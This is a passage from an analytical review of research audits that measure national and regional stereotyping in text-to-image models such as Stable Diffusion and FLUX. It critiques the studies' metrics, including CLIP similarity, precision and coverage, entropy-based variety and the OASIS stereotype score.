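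For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default images were closer to the stereotyped set than to the non-stereotyped one. If there were no pull, this would happen for about half of them, or 67 or 68, so chance can't explain the result. Some of the averages, taken over all the attributes tested for a group, are as follows:

| Group | Default and stereotyped | Default and non-stereotyped | Stereotyped and non-stereotyped |
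|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian | 0.963 | 0.951 | 0.945 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.910 |
| Canadian | 0.944 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Swiss | 0.883 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Japanese | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.855 |

In the printed examples, rich and poor Bangladeshis look much alike, and both look like the default Bangladeshi, while rich and poor Swiss people look different. This is a larger test of what Bianchi and colleagues had noticed with the African man and his mansion, and it has the control that their test lacked. Because Stable Diffusion 1.4 distinguishes rich from poor for the Swiss, its failure to do so for Bangladeshis can't simply be a general inability to follow the word "rich".

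The paper's abstract also claims that the pull is stronger for nationalities from the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But if strength means how much closer the default is to the stereotype than to the alternative, the pull is weaker for Bangladeshis (0.03) than for the Swiss (0.05) or Canadians (0.13). The Global South stands out in the last column of the table, which shows that its pictures stay similar whatever trait the prompt asks for. This homogenisation, or failure to respond to the prompt, seems to me a more serious problem for users than a default that leans one way.

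The count of 121 also has a less alarming explanation. Non-stereotypical attributes are visual attributes that SeeGULL doesn't list for the group, and some may be odd ones that change a picture a lot. Even in real photographs, "a Swiss snake charmer" would look less like an ordinary Swiss person than "a rich Swiss person" would. The count shows that the model has learned which attributes go with which nationality, but not that it exaggerates them.

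Homogenisation continued after version 1.4. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) found that SDXL also makes people of the same race resemble one another. The study concerns race rather than nationality, but it suggests that a larger model doesn't remove the problem.

### Where "a person" comes from

Ghosh and Caliskan asked who appears when the prompt names no nationality. Their basic prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and the other 135 prompts added a gender, a continent or country, or both. They used random seeds because ordinary users generate images that way.

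The images of "a person" were most similar to those of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), followed by Oceania (0.64), Latin America (0.49), Asia (0.43) and Africa (0.41). The paper's abstract swaps the figures for Asia and Africa, but the results table and the summary by the University of Washington (2023), where both researchers worked, give them correctly. Among countries, the United States scored highest (0.77), while Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31) scored lowest.

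A representative "person" would be Asian more often than not, because Asia has about 60% of the world's population. The scores are therefore good evidence of a Western default for people, like the one Bianchi and colleagues found for front doors. They are better evidence than the front-door finding in one respect, because they cover every inhabited continent.

Prompts that name only a continent also produce people who resemble some nationalities more than others. Images of "a person from Asia" were much more similar to those of people from China (similarity 0.73) and Japan (0.72) than India (0.49) or Bangladesh (0.42), although India is the world's most populous country. Images of "a person from Africa" were much more similar to those of people from Nigeria (0.73) than Egypt (0.30).

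The contrast was sharpest in Oceania. "A person from Oceania" scored 0.77 with Australians and 0.74 with New Zealanders, but 0.31 with Papua New Guineans. Ghosh and Caliskan describe this as the erasure of Indigenous peoples, who they say form a majority in Oceania. They are wrong about the majority, because well over half of Oceania's people live in Australia, where most are of European or Asian descent. A representative set of 50 pictures would therefore show mostly Australians and New Zealanders, but it should also include about ten people from Papua New Guinea, where around a fifth of the region's population lives. Ghosh and Caliskan's sample pictures for Oceania show only light-skinned faces. Ghosh's statement to the university that there was "a near-complete erasure" of Indigenous identities doesn't depend on the mistaken population figure.

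Ghosh and Caliskan also tried to measure how varied each country's pictures were. For prompts about people from the United States, Britain, Germany and a few other rich countries, the similarities between pictures from the same prompt had a variance of 0.1 to 0.12. For Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, the variance was below 0.01. They interpret the low variance as homogenisation.

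But a low variance only means that the pairs of pictures are all about equally similar, which can be true even if the pictures in every pair look very different. The average similarity would have been the right number to report. The Papua New Guinean case is also doubtful because "a person from Papua New Guinea" scored just 0.31 with both "a man from Papua New Guinea" and "a woman from Papua New Guinea". Those scores should be high if the model had one stock image of Papua New Guineans.

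### Sexualised pictures of women

Ghosh and Caliskan began studying sexualised images only after noticing that Stable Diffusion was returning black squares, which its safety filter puts in place of pictures it classes as unsafe. The squares were especially common for women from Latin American countries. The pictures of these women that passed the filter often emphasised their breasts and hips, while pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots.

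The researchers then ran the pictures through a separate classifier that sorts images into five categories, including "sexy" and "neutral". The average "sexy" scores for women were:

| Country | "Sexy" score | "Neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
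| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Britain | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the sexualisation of women of colour that the paper describes. Latin American women score distinctly high, but Ethiopian and Japanese women score below British women, and Egyptian women score below Americans. The model seems to have learned a specific stereotype about Latin America, much as it had learned to associate Iraq with war. Indian women are a borderline case. Their average "sexy" score is more than twice the British one but far below their "neutral" score, and the researchers count an image as unsafe only if "sexy" scores higher than "neutral".

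The exact scores may be wrong. If the classifier's five probabilities add up to 1, as they normally do in this kind of model, there must be an error in the averaging or reporting, because the averages for two categories add up to 1.24 for Colombia. The British score is also 0.16 in the table but 0.11 in the text. Still, a small error wouldn't erase the difference between 0.77 and 0.16. The filter also removed 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, so the scores for those countries are probably too low. The researchers checked the pictures by eye as well.

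### Sorting pictures without racial labels

Counting how many generated people are Black or Asian requires someone to assign a race to people who don't exist. Luccioni and colleagues objected that ethnicity depends on how people identify themselves and can't be determined from a face. They looked for a way to measure diversity without assigning race or ethnicity.

The study used two separate sets of pictures. The prompt for the first was "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", with 17 options for ethnicity and four for gender, including leaving each one out. Three models each made ten pictures for each of the 68 resulting prompts, for a total of 2,040. The ethnicity words came from the US census and common synonyms, such as "Latinx" and "First Nations". The second set showed people in various jobs, with no ethnicity or gender in the prompt. No prompt combined an ethnicity with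 a named job, so the study doesn't show how the models depict a "Hispanic doctor", for example.

The researchers converted the first set of pictures into embeddings and used an algorithm to cluster similar ones, without giving it the prompts. They then looked up the prompts behind each cluster and assigned each job picture to the cluster it most resembled.

In the published version of their study, Luccioni and colleagues used 24 clusters and found that 40.1% of the job pictures fell into one of them. The prompts behind that cluster mostly named "Caucasian", "White" or no ethnicity, and a man or no gender. Leaving out the ethnicity therefore gives much the same picture as writing "White". The two largest clusters in which "Black" and "African American" were prominent received 2.7% and 1.9% of the job pictures.

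The preprint measures the loss of variety with entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of pictures in cluster $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is 0 when all the pictures are in one cluster and, with 12 clusters, about 3.58 when they are evenly spread. With ethnicity and gender in the prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 3.40, version 2 scored 3.43 and DALL-E 2 scored 3.35. For the job pictures, the scores fell to 2.30, 1.86 and 1.36. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy makes these easier to picture. The variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures fell from the equivalent of about ten and a half equally used clusters to about five, and DALL-E 2's fell from about ten to fewer than three. All three models could draw a wide range of people when asked, but they didn't do so by default.

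One of the 12 clusters consisted almost entirely of pictures generated for "Native American", "American Indian", "Indigenous American" and "First Nations", with men, women and non-binary people together. Pictures of White people, by contrast, split into mostly male and mostly female clusters. The ethnicity word therefore affected the grouping more than gender did for Native Americans. Using a search tool built for the project, the researchers also found many stereotypical feathered headdresses, even though the prompts had asked for people at work.

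Identity descriptors don't always reduce a group to one type. In a finer division into 48 clusters, "Latino", "Latinx" and "Hispanic" were the most common descriptors in six clusters, whose pictures varied in skin tone and hair even among people of the same gender.

Because the researchers clustered pictures from three models together, some clusters reflect a model's style as much as the ethnicity of the people pictured. If style played no part, each model would supply about a third of every cluster. But the preprint's tables show that DALL-E 2 supplied 69% of one cluster in the coarse division, and Stable Diffusion 2 supplied 79% of another, which consisted of Native American pictures and contained none from DALL-E 2. Clustering each model's pictures separately would have shown how much style affected the results.

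### Measuring with CLIP

The stereotypical pull measure and Ghosh and Caliskan's similarity scores both depend on CLIP's image encoder. If CLIP represents some countries inaccurately, the audits may attribute CLIP's errors to Stable Diffusion.

Ghosh and Caliskan answered that Stable Diffusion uses the same embeddings, but the version they tested does not. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) still cites their argument to conclude that measuring with CLIP adds no bias. That audit found that people from the Global South wear very similar clothes in Stable Diffusion's pictures whatever they are doing, while Americans and Britons are dressed for the activity, such as golf or hiking.

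The argument would fail even if the encoders were identical, because an audit that used the generator's encoder would miss the errors that encoder caused. Sharing an encoder also doesn't prevent false alarms. If CLIP was trained on few photographs of Bangladeshis and learned to tell them apart poorly, it would give high similarity scores to any two pictures of Bangladeshis, including real photographs of people who look nothing alike. This could partly explain the high scores for the Global South in ViSAGe. Running the same calculation on real photographs of rich and poor Bangladeshis and Swiss people would show how much, but neither audit did so.

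Jha and colleagues found direct evidence that CLIP can add stereotypes of its own. They tried to replace their annotators with an automatic system that used CLIP embeddings to caption the pictures, and then searched the captions for stereotypes. For Indians, the system produced "cow" and "elephant", which weren't necessarily in the pictures. The stereotypes it found also had a high likelihood according to the human annotators only 44.69% of the time.

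CLIP's text embeddings are skewed as well. In *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), the embedding for "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse", while "firefighter" is closer to "male firefighter". Using OpenCLIP instead may not help much. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found that gender-neutral prompts were closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones in version 1.4, which uses CLIP, and in versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use OpenCLIP. These results are about gender, and results for nationality could differ, but both encoders were trained on captioned web images, so they likely share some errors.

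Comparing several measures is better than relying on one. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examines images of people in impractical traditional dress during everyday activities. It compares CLIP with ALIGN, a similar model, and with GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model that accepts images. Ghosh and Caliskan's labelling by eye provides a similar check, and it agreed well with their similarity scores.

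Luccioni and colleagues tried both CLIP and BLIP and chose BLIP because it grouped the ethnicity and gender words more neatly. That is a sensible way to build clusters, but it means their neatness is partly a result of the choice. BLIP also isn't fully independent of Stable Diffusion, since much of its training data came from an earlier LAION collection. The Native American pictures, which visibly include headdresses, separate from the others with both encoders, so that result doesn't depend on the choice.

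## Audits of generated houses, cars, streets and landscapes

Like Bianchi and colleagues in their test of household objects, other teams used prompts that named an object and a place but no person, such as a car in Nigeria. If the place name makes the street around the car look poorer, the model can't be matching the street to a person's face or clothes.

Researchers need something to compare a generated street with to judge whether it misrepresents a country. Some asked people who live there, and others used photographs taken there. The largest audit instead measured how much the generated pictures differed from one another.

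### What residents recognise

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, surveyed 540 people in 27 countries. Each person rated 80 pictures of ten common things: a city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Half the pictures came from Stable Diffusion and the rest from DALL-E 2. Half the prompts named the rater's country and the rest named no country. The raters scored how well each picture reflected their own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). To catch careless raters, the researchers added trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes labelled as apples.

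These are some of the average scores for Stable Diffusion:

| Country | No country in prompt | Country in prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 | 3.51 | 0.05 |
| India | 3.03 | 3.48 | 0.45 |
| South Africa | 2.78 | 3.02 | 0.24 |
| Mexico | 2.45 | 3.49 | 1.04 |
| Chile | 2.04 | 2.62 | 0.58 |
| Greece | 1.97 | 3.22 | 1.25 |
| Japan | 1.94 | 3.13 | 1.19 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.44 | 3.19 | 0.75 |

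Americans gave almost the same score whether or not the prompt named their country, as you would expect if the default picture is already American. Greeks and Japanese people recognised little in the pictures until the prompt named Greece or Japan. Naming the country raised scores more for DALL-E 2, by an average of 1.44 points.

The gains are more trustworthy than the differences between countries. About 20 residents rated the pictures for each country, and people in one country may rate more generously than people in another. That generosity cancels out in the gains because the same people rated both kinds of picture.

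Even so, the country's name may not account for the whole gain. The prompts that named a country also included the word "typical", and the others didn't. A flag is also an odd thing to include, because one generated without a country name will almost certainly be wrong. If the flag's score rose from 1 to 5, that alone would add 0.4 points to the ten-item average.

India's second place is surprising. Basu and colleagues found that a country's score on prompts that named no country rose with its population (a correlation of 0.64) but had no relation to its income per head (−0.03). They suggest that populous countries supply more of the training images. But India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the survey, also have the two highest scores, so the correlation depends heavily on them.

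The survey can't settle the dispute about African poverty. The researchers tried to recruit people in 88 countries, but got no answers from Ethiopia, two from Nigeria and three from Kenya, so South Africa is the only African country in the results. The survey also can't detect homogenisation, because each person saw only two Stable Diffusion pictures of a house with the country named, and might recognise both even if the model never produced any other kind.

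The researchers also tested whether CLIP could replace the raters. Given two pictures, CLIP picked the one residents considered more representative 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. But it was good at detecting the effect of naming a country in the prompt. When residents gave a higher score to the Stable Diffusion picture whose prompt named their country, CLIP did too 96.4% of the time. CLIP seems to measure how strongly a picture suggests a country, which can be very strongly if the picture is stereotyped.

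### Precision and coverage

In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2023) compared generated pictures with real photographs, mainly from GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects photographed by residents of six regions: Africa, the Americas, Europe, West Asia, East Asia and Southeast Asia. They chose 27 objects and took 180 photographs of each from every region. They generated matching sets of pictures with five models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and used Inception V3, an image-recognition network, to turn every image into an embedding.

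Around the embedding of each photograph they drew an imaginary ball, just big enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours among the other photographs (the third nearest, say). A generated picture inside the ball counts as resembling that photograph. Two measures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{generated pictures inside at least one ball}}{\text{all generated pictures}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{balls with at least one generated picture inside}}{\text{all balls}}$$

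Suppose 20 real photographs show cars, 16 on paved roads and 4 on dirt roads, and a model generates 20 pictures. Eighteen of the pictures fall inside the balls around the four dirt-road photographs, with at least one in each, and the other two fall outside every ball. Precision is 18/20, or 0.9, because nearly every picture resembles a real photograph. Coverage is only 4/20, or 0.2, because no picture resembles any of the 16 paved-road photographs. Pictures that repeat a stereotype true of a few places can therefore have high precision and low coverage.

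The balls are larger where photographs of real cars differ a lot from one another, and a generated image is more likely to fall inside a larger ball. A score of 0.4 for one region therefore isn't quite equivalent to 0.4 for another.

When the prompts named only an object, the pictures matched the photographs from all six regions about equally well. This seems to conflict with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that 99% of plain front doors were closest to North American ones. The results probably differ because Bianchi and colleagues compared the plain pictures with the model's own pictures of Africa and Asia. If the model exaggerates how African doors look, a plain door will look very different from its African doors but not from real ones. GeoDE may also hide some of the Western default, because its rules require the object to fill at least a quarter of the photograph, which leaves less room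 for the surroundings.

Regional differences appeared once the prompts named a region. Precision and coverage were lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert landscapes, which are rare in the photographs. Stoves "in West Asia" were often round basins of coal or stood outdoors.

Prompts that named a country usually produced less stereotyped images than prompts that named a region. When prompts named African countries, the cars included sedans as well as SUVs and had more infrastructure around them, although the landscape was still mostly rural. Tests that use only the word "Africa" therefore probably exaggerate the stereotyping that a user who types "Nigeria" will see.

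Naming a place in the prompt can also cause the model to leave out the requested object. When Hall and colleagues asked for a bag in a particular country, some of the images that matched the word "bag" worst showed the country's flag. A paid version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 often left out the object and generated an outdoor scene.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Dollar Street, a collection whose photographers sought out poor and remote households. Adding a region to the prompt had made most models' pictures less like GeoDE's photographs of that region, but it made the pictures of Africa more like Dollar Street's. The generated pictures of Africa are closer to the homes of poor Africans than to what GeoDE's contributors photographed, and neither collection is a random sample of the continent. Reports that a model's pictures of Africa are unrealistic should therefore name the photographs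 used for comparison.

### Separating the car from the road

A low score for the prompt "car in Africa" could be due to the car, the road, or both. In *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) found a way to score the car and the road separately. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, photographs from GeoDE and prompts of this form.

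For each picture, one program found the object and drew a box around it, and a second program traced its outline inside the box. The researchers treated everything outside the outline as background. They then processed the picture with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small square patches, and calculated precision and coverage separately for objects and backgrounds. The object scores used only patches that contained some of the object, and the background scores used only the remaining patches. The researchers dropped three kinds of object, including hand soap, because the programs often failed to find them in the photographs, which left 24.

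On average, the objects were more realistic than the backgrounds, with a precision of 0.62 against 0.48. Average coverage was 0.38 for both, but background coverage varied far more between regions. Southeast Asia had the best background coverage, twice that of Africa, which had the worst at 0.28. For objects, the best region had only 1.2 times the coverage of the worst.

Most of the regional difference is in the setting. Sureddy and colleagues report that regional disparities are 1.7 times larger for backgrounds than for objects, which is 2 divided by 1.2. Subtracting the scores instead gives a gap between the best and worst regions of about 0.28 for backgrounds, four times the gap of 0.07 for objects.

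As in the example of the 20 cars, the generated backgrounds for Africa had fairly high precision but low coverage, meaning that they mostly resembled real African backgrounds but showed only a small part of their range. The researchers think this is because GeoDE contains a few African photographs with sandy, empty backgrounds, and most of the generated pictures resemble them. More than 50 generated pictures fell inside the ball around a single photograph. Paved streets, plain grey walls and ordinary indoor scenes were common in the real photographs but rare in the generated ones.

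The researchers also inspected all the generated cars "in Africa" by eye. More than 90% were dirty and rusty, and none was a red sedan, although GeoDE has photographs of red sedans in Africa. The researchers planned at least 170 pictures of each object in each region, so they could provide the kind of count that Bianchi and colleagues' pairs of pictures lacked. The count would be more useful with a matching one for the real photographs, which the paper doesn't give.

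Images of European objects were also stereotyped. Cooking pots "in Europe" often stood outdoors against brick walls or on stony ground, while the real ones were in kitchens. Other European objects appeared in front of large historic stone buildings. This may be partly because "in Europe" can be read as a request to show Europe. The backgrounds became more varied when the prompt used "European bag" instead of "bag in Europe".

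### Counting roads, walls and signs of wealth

Abhipsa Basu, who led the survey of residents, later worked with another team on a much larger audit, *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The team generated 160,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 Medium and 3.5 and with FLUX.1. Each model made 250 pictures of each of ten objects (such as a house, a car, a dog and a plate of food) for each of 16 countries. The prompts were plain, such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria".

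A vision-language model, which is a language model that can also answer questions about images, then examined the pictures. The researchers mainly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rated each picture on two scales:

| Rating | Affluence of the whole scene | Maintenance of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impoverished | Severely damaged |
| 2 | Low | Poor |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4 | High | Well maintained |
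| 5 | Luxury | Excellent |

Affluence and maintenance scores can differ for the same image. An image of a clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while one of a dusty sports car in Egypt scored 5 for affluence and 2 for maintenance.

Gemini also answered multiple-choice questions about each object, such as whether a roof was flat or sloped, and about its background. For outdoor scenes, one question was whether the ground was a paved road, a dirt or gravel road, natural ground, or a tiled surface like a courtyard. Before answering each of these questions, Gemini checked that the feature was visible. It could choose more than one answer, or none.

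To measure variety, the researchers started from the entropy $H$ of the answers, as Luccioni and colleagues did for clusters of portraits, but with natural logarithms. Raising $e$ to the power of $H$ gives the Hill number, which ecologists use to express how many species a habitat effectively contains. With $K$ possible answers, the variety score is

$$D = \frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1}$$

which is 0 when every picture has the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally common. Take an invented set of pictures in which 77% of cars are on dirt roads, 15% on natural ground, 5% on paved roads and 3% on tiles. Then $H$ is about 0.74 and $e^H$ about 2.10, as if the set contained just over two equally common types of road. The score $D$ is 1.10/3, or about 0.37.

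The score depends only on how evenly the answers are spread, so it would still be 0.37 if the shares for dirt and paved roads were swapped. A score of 1 is not the right target either, because it would require a quarter of all cars to be shown in something like a tiled courtyard.

The raw answers are therefore more informative than the variety scores. Across the four models, 77% of Nigerian cars had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of American cars had a paved one. Dense buildings appeared in 57% of the Indian pictures but 17% of those for the United Arab Emirates. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick. Brick is the usual material in England, but most modern housing in Egypt is concrete and brick. Some of the "stone" houses may be mislabelled, since the list of materials didn't include plaster or adobe.

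Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, with average ratings of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain looked the richest, with averages of 3.53 and 4.30. Some of this gap is real, and the ratings alone don't show how much of it is exaggeration.

For every country, the generated pictures show objects outdoors far more often than the real photographs in GeoDE do, which makes a stereotyped landscape much more likely to appear behind them. About 4% of bags and cooking pots are outdoors in the real photographs, compared with 96% of bags and 99% of cooking pots in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures and 65% of bags and 43% of pots in FLUX.1's. Hall and colleagues had earlier noticed that naming a region moved dogs outdoors.

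### Newer models

The newer models in GeoDiv were no more varied than Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Source of pictures | Variety of objects | Variety of backgrounds | Overall, including affluence and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
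| Real photographs (GeoDE) | 0.60 | 0.42 | not combined |

Stability AI had advertised that version 3.5 would vary more from one seed to the next, but in this audit it had the least varied objects and backgrounds of the four models. Hall and colleagues had already found lower precision and coverage for version 2.1 than for 1.5. They suggested that extra training on attractive pictures had moved 2.1 further from ordinary photographs. Real photographs were much more varied than generated pictures in *GeoDiv*, and in *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) they were on average 2.7 times as diverse on another measure of visual variety.

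FLUX.1 has the lowest overall score for a different reason. Its objects and backgrounds vary slightly more than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but nearly everything in its images is in perfect condition. Its average maintenance rating is 4.73, and its variety score for maintenance is 0.15. Its scenes also look wealthier, with an average affluence of 3.82 against 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew Nigerian houses as poor, run-down and rural, with average ratings of 1.74 for affluence and 2.02 for maintenance. FLUX.1 drew multi-storey Nigerian houses with lawns and porches, which averaged 4.15 and 4.99. These houses are hardly more Nigerian, because FLUX.1 drew much the same ones for India, Britain and the United States. FLUX.1 also tended to put Nigerian cars on unpaved roads, although it usually puts cars on paved ones. A single average for "stereotyping" would hide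 the fact that a newer model can stop drawing a country's houses as poor but still put its cars on dirt roads.

The decline in variety may be smaller than the scores indicate, because mistakes can also make a model's pictures look varied. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this problem in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, which tested how words for ethnicity, gender and age change the objects that models draw. They gave five models, including SDXL and FLUX.2 Pro, prompts such as "car for Asian people, one product only, no people". SDXL's pictures were among the most varied, but 56% of them broke the instructions, for example by showing several products. The older Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew some stoves for *GeoDiv* that were so distorted that Gemini couldn't identify the type of cooktop.

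Choi and colleagues also report that in 26.6% of cases (852 out of 3,200), all 20 pictures in a set were identical in some respect, such as colour. Those cases include prompts that named no group and features such as whether the background contains text, where 20 identical answers would be unremarkable. In their examples for ethnicity, one model drew black backpacks for Black people and white cars for White people, but it may have treated the words as colours. Nationality words such as "Nigerian" don't have this ambiguity.

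### Do richer or poorer countries get less variety?

Basu and colleagues found in *GeoDiv* that pictures of richer countries were slightly less varied. The correlation between a country's overall variety score and its income per head was −0.28. This seems to contradict the audits of people, in which pictures of the Global South were less varied.

The correlation is too weak to be much evidence of a contradiction. With only 16 countries, it would have to reach about 0.5 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.34 for India, one of the poorest countries in the sample, to 0.41 for Egypt. Japan, Britain and the United States had the next lowest scores after India, at 0.36 to 0.37.

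Jha and colleagues' comparison of rich and poor Bangladeshis measures how much the pictures change when the prompt changes, while *GeoDiv* measures how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. A model could draw many kinds of Bangladeshi street by default and still draw the same range of streets when "rich" is added to the prompt.

Generated pictures can also score as varied while leaving out settings that appear in real photographs. Suppose half of a model's Nigerian cars stand on dirt roads and half on grass, while 85% of its American cars stand on paved roads and 5% on each of the other three surfaces. With four possible surfaces, the *GeoDiv* score is 0.33 for the Nigerian pictures and 0.27 for the American ones. The Nigerian pictures count as more varied, although none shows a paved road. A coverage measure would detect the omission, because photographs of Nigerian cars on paved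 roads would have no generated pictures near them. Sureddy and colleagues found that African backgrounds had the worst coverage of all.

Rich countries also get narrow default images. In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a fast version of FLUX.1 for 150 street views of each US state, each state capital and "USA". Many of the states looked different from one another, with deserts in the Southwest and mountains in the Mountain West. But the pictures for "USA" mostly showed big-city streets. Those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were most similar to its pictures of Illinois and least similar to its pictures of Arizona.

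A tilt towards cities is reasonable because most Americans live in urban areas and the prompt asked for a street view, but the near-absence of small towns and deserts is less reasonable. A name alone can also determine the setting. In the same study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave Olympia, the capital of Washington State, buildings that looked ancient Greek.

Applying the same measure to both kinds of picture could resolve the apparent clash. Researchers could calculate coverage for portraits, using real photographs of people from each country, or ask questions like *GeoDiv*'s about clothes and hair. The current evidence is compatible with narrow defaults everywhere and with worse results for the Global South, whose pictures leave out more of what real photographs show and change less when the user asks for something else.

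### Vision-language models as judges

The results in *GeoDiv* depend on Gemini, which answered millions of questions about 160,000 pictures, too many to answer by hand. The researchers checked its answers about objects and backgrounds against those of three crowdworkers on 240 questions, and it agreed with the majority 86% of the time. This is far better than CLIP did in the survey of residents, but Gemini's task was easier, because seeing whether a road is paved takes less judgement than deciding which of two streets looks more like home.

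The check had only about 15 questions per country (240 across 16 countries), too few to show whether Gemini makes more mistakes about Nigerian pictures than American ones.

The researchers recruited three residents of each country to rate the affluence and maintenance shown in 40 pictures of it. Gemini's ratings had an average rank correlation with the residents' ratings of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The residents' ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with one another, so Gemini did about as well as could be expected. Its correlation with the residents was highest for affluence in Mexico and India, at around 0.9, and lowest for maintenance in Britain, at 0.37.

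No Nigerians or Turks took part, because the researchers couldn't find any on the platform they used. Nigeria is one of the three countries that Gemini rated poorest, so one of the audit's main findings lacks the check that supports the others.

Even where residents took part, a correlation within one country can't reveal a bias against the whole country. If Gemini rated every Colombian picture one point lower than Colombians did, the order of the pictures would be the same and the correlation would still be perfect. But Colombia would look a point poorer than it should, and the gap between the poorest-looking and richest-looking countries is only 1.2 points. The researchers already have the data to check for this by comparing Gemini's average rating for each country with the residents' average.

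Using a second judge helps to some extent. On a subset of the pictures, variety scores from Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model, had an average correlation of 0.83 with Gemini's, but the correlation was below 0.4 for the backgrounds of bags and chairs in the real photographs. Choi and colleagues repeated their measurements with other judges and got similar results. A member of their team checked 1,040 of the main judge's answers and agreed with 92.3% of them. But vision-language models are trained on much the same web images, so they may share a tendency to describe an African street as poor.

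Gemini was least reliable when asked how strongly each picture displayed the traditions of its country. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with residents' ratings, so the researchers reported results for just the six countries where it did best. In those countries, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 3.28 out of 5, while the real photographs averaged 1.87. If these ratings are right, the generated pictures display more local tradition than the photographs do. That fits the flags on the bags, but it depends on Gemini's least reliable judgements. The counts of dirt roads and outdoor cooking pots are safer evidence because anyone can check them by looking at the pictures.

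## Comparisons of generated images with real-world rates

Someone who types "a photo of a Mexican person" presumably wants something in the picture to suggest Mexico. Differences between countries' pictures are therefore partly what users ask for, and they don't prove stereotyping. A stronger test is whether the pictures show a feature, such as a moustache or a turban, more often than it occurs in the country.

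The features that make a group recognisable are often uncommon in it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with a model that combines economics and psychology. When people picture a group, they think first of the types that are most distinctive of it, which the researchers measure as

$$R = \frac{\Pr(t \mid G)}{\Pr(t \mid -G)}$$

where $t$ is the type, $G$ the group and $-G$ a comparison group. Red hair comes to mind for the Irish because this ratio is high, although only about 10% of Irish people have it. Old age comes to mind for Floridians, although only about 17% of them are over 65. These stereotypes have a "kernel of truth" because they start from a real difference, which people then exaggerate. Classifier-free guidance could have a similar effect, since it magnifies whatever the prompt makes likelier than an empty prompt does.

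### How OASIS defines a stereotype

Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, turned the comparison with reality into a set of measures called OASIS. Let $C$ be a concept such as "Iranian", $A$ an attribute such as a beard, and $\mathcal{D}$ a set of generated pictures. The stereotype score is

$$\Psi(A \mid \mathcal{D}, C) = \max\left(0,\; P(A \mid \mathcal{D}, C) - P^*(A \mid C)\right)$$

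where $P$ is the share of pictures that show the attribute and $P^*$ is its share in reality. The pictures contain a stereotype if the score reaches a chosen margin, $\zeta$. If 34% of Iranians have beards and 84% of the pictures show one, the score is 50 percentage points.

Many earlier automated audits used statistical parity, which requires an attribute to appear in half the images. By that standard, half of generated Iranians should wear turbans, although the paper puts the real share of Iranians who wear them at 0.2%. Parity also ignores the direction of a bias. A model that generates mostly female doctors is biased, but it doesn't repeat the stereotype that doctors are men, so its stereotype score for "man" is zero.

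Dehdashtian and colleagues call this the sociological definition of a stereotype and cite Bordalo and colleagues for it. But Bordalo and colleagues describe the sociological approach as treating stereotypes as fundamentally incorrect and derogatory. They follow a psychological approach instead, in which stereotypes exaggerate real differences and can be flattering. The OASIS score fits this approach better. It can't distinguish an insulting exaggeration from a harmless one, so a separate rating of offensiveness, like the one in ViSAGe, is still useful.

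Dehdashtian and colleagues also criticise the ViSAGe ratio for ignoring direction. This seems wrong to me, because the ratio rises only when a group's listed stereotypes appear more often than random attributes. However, the ratio doesn't account for how common those attributes are in the real world. OASIS counts only the excess over the real-world rate, so a feature that appears as often in the images as in reality doesn't raise its score.

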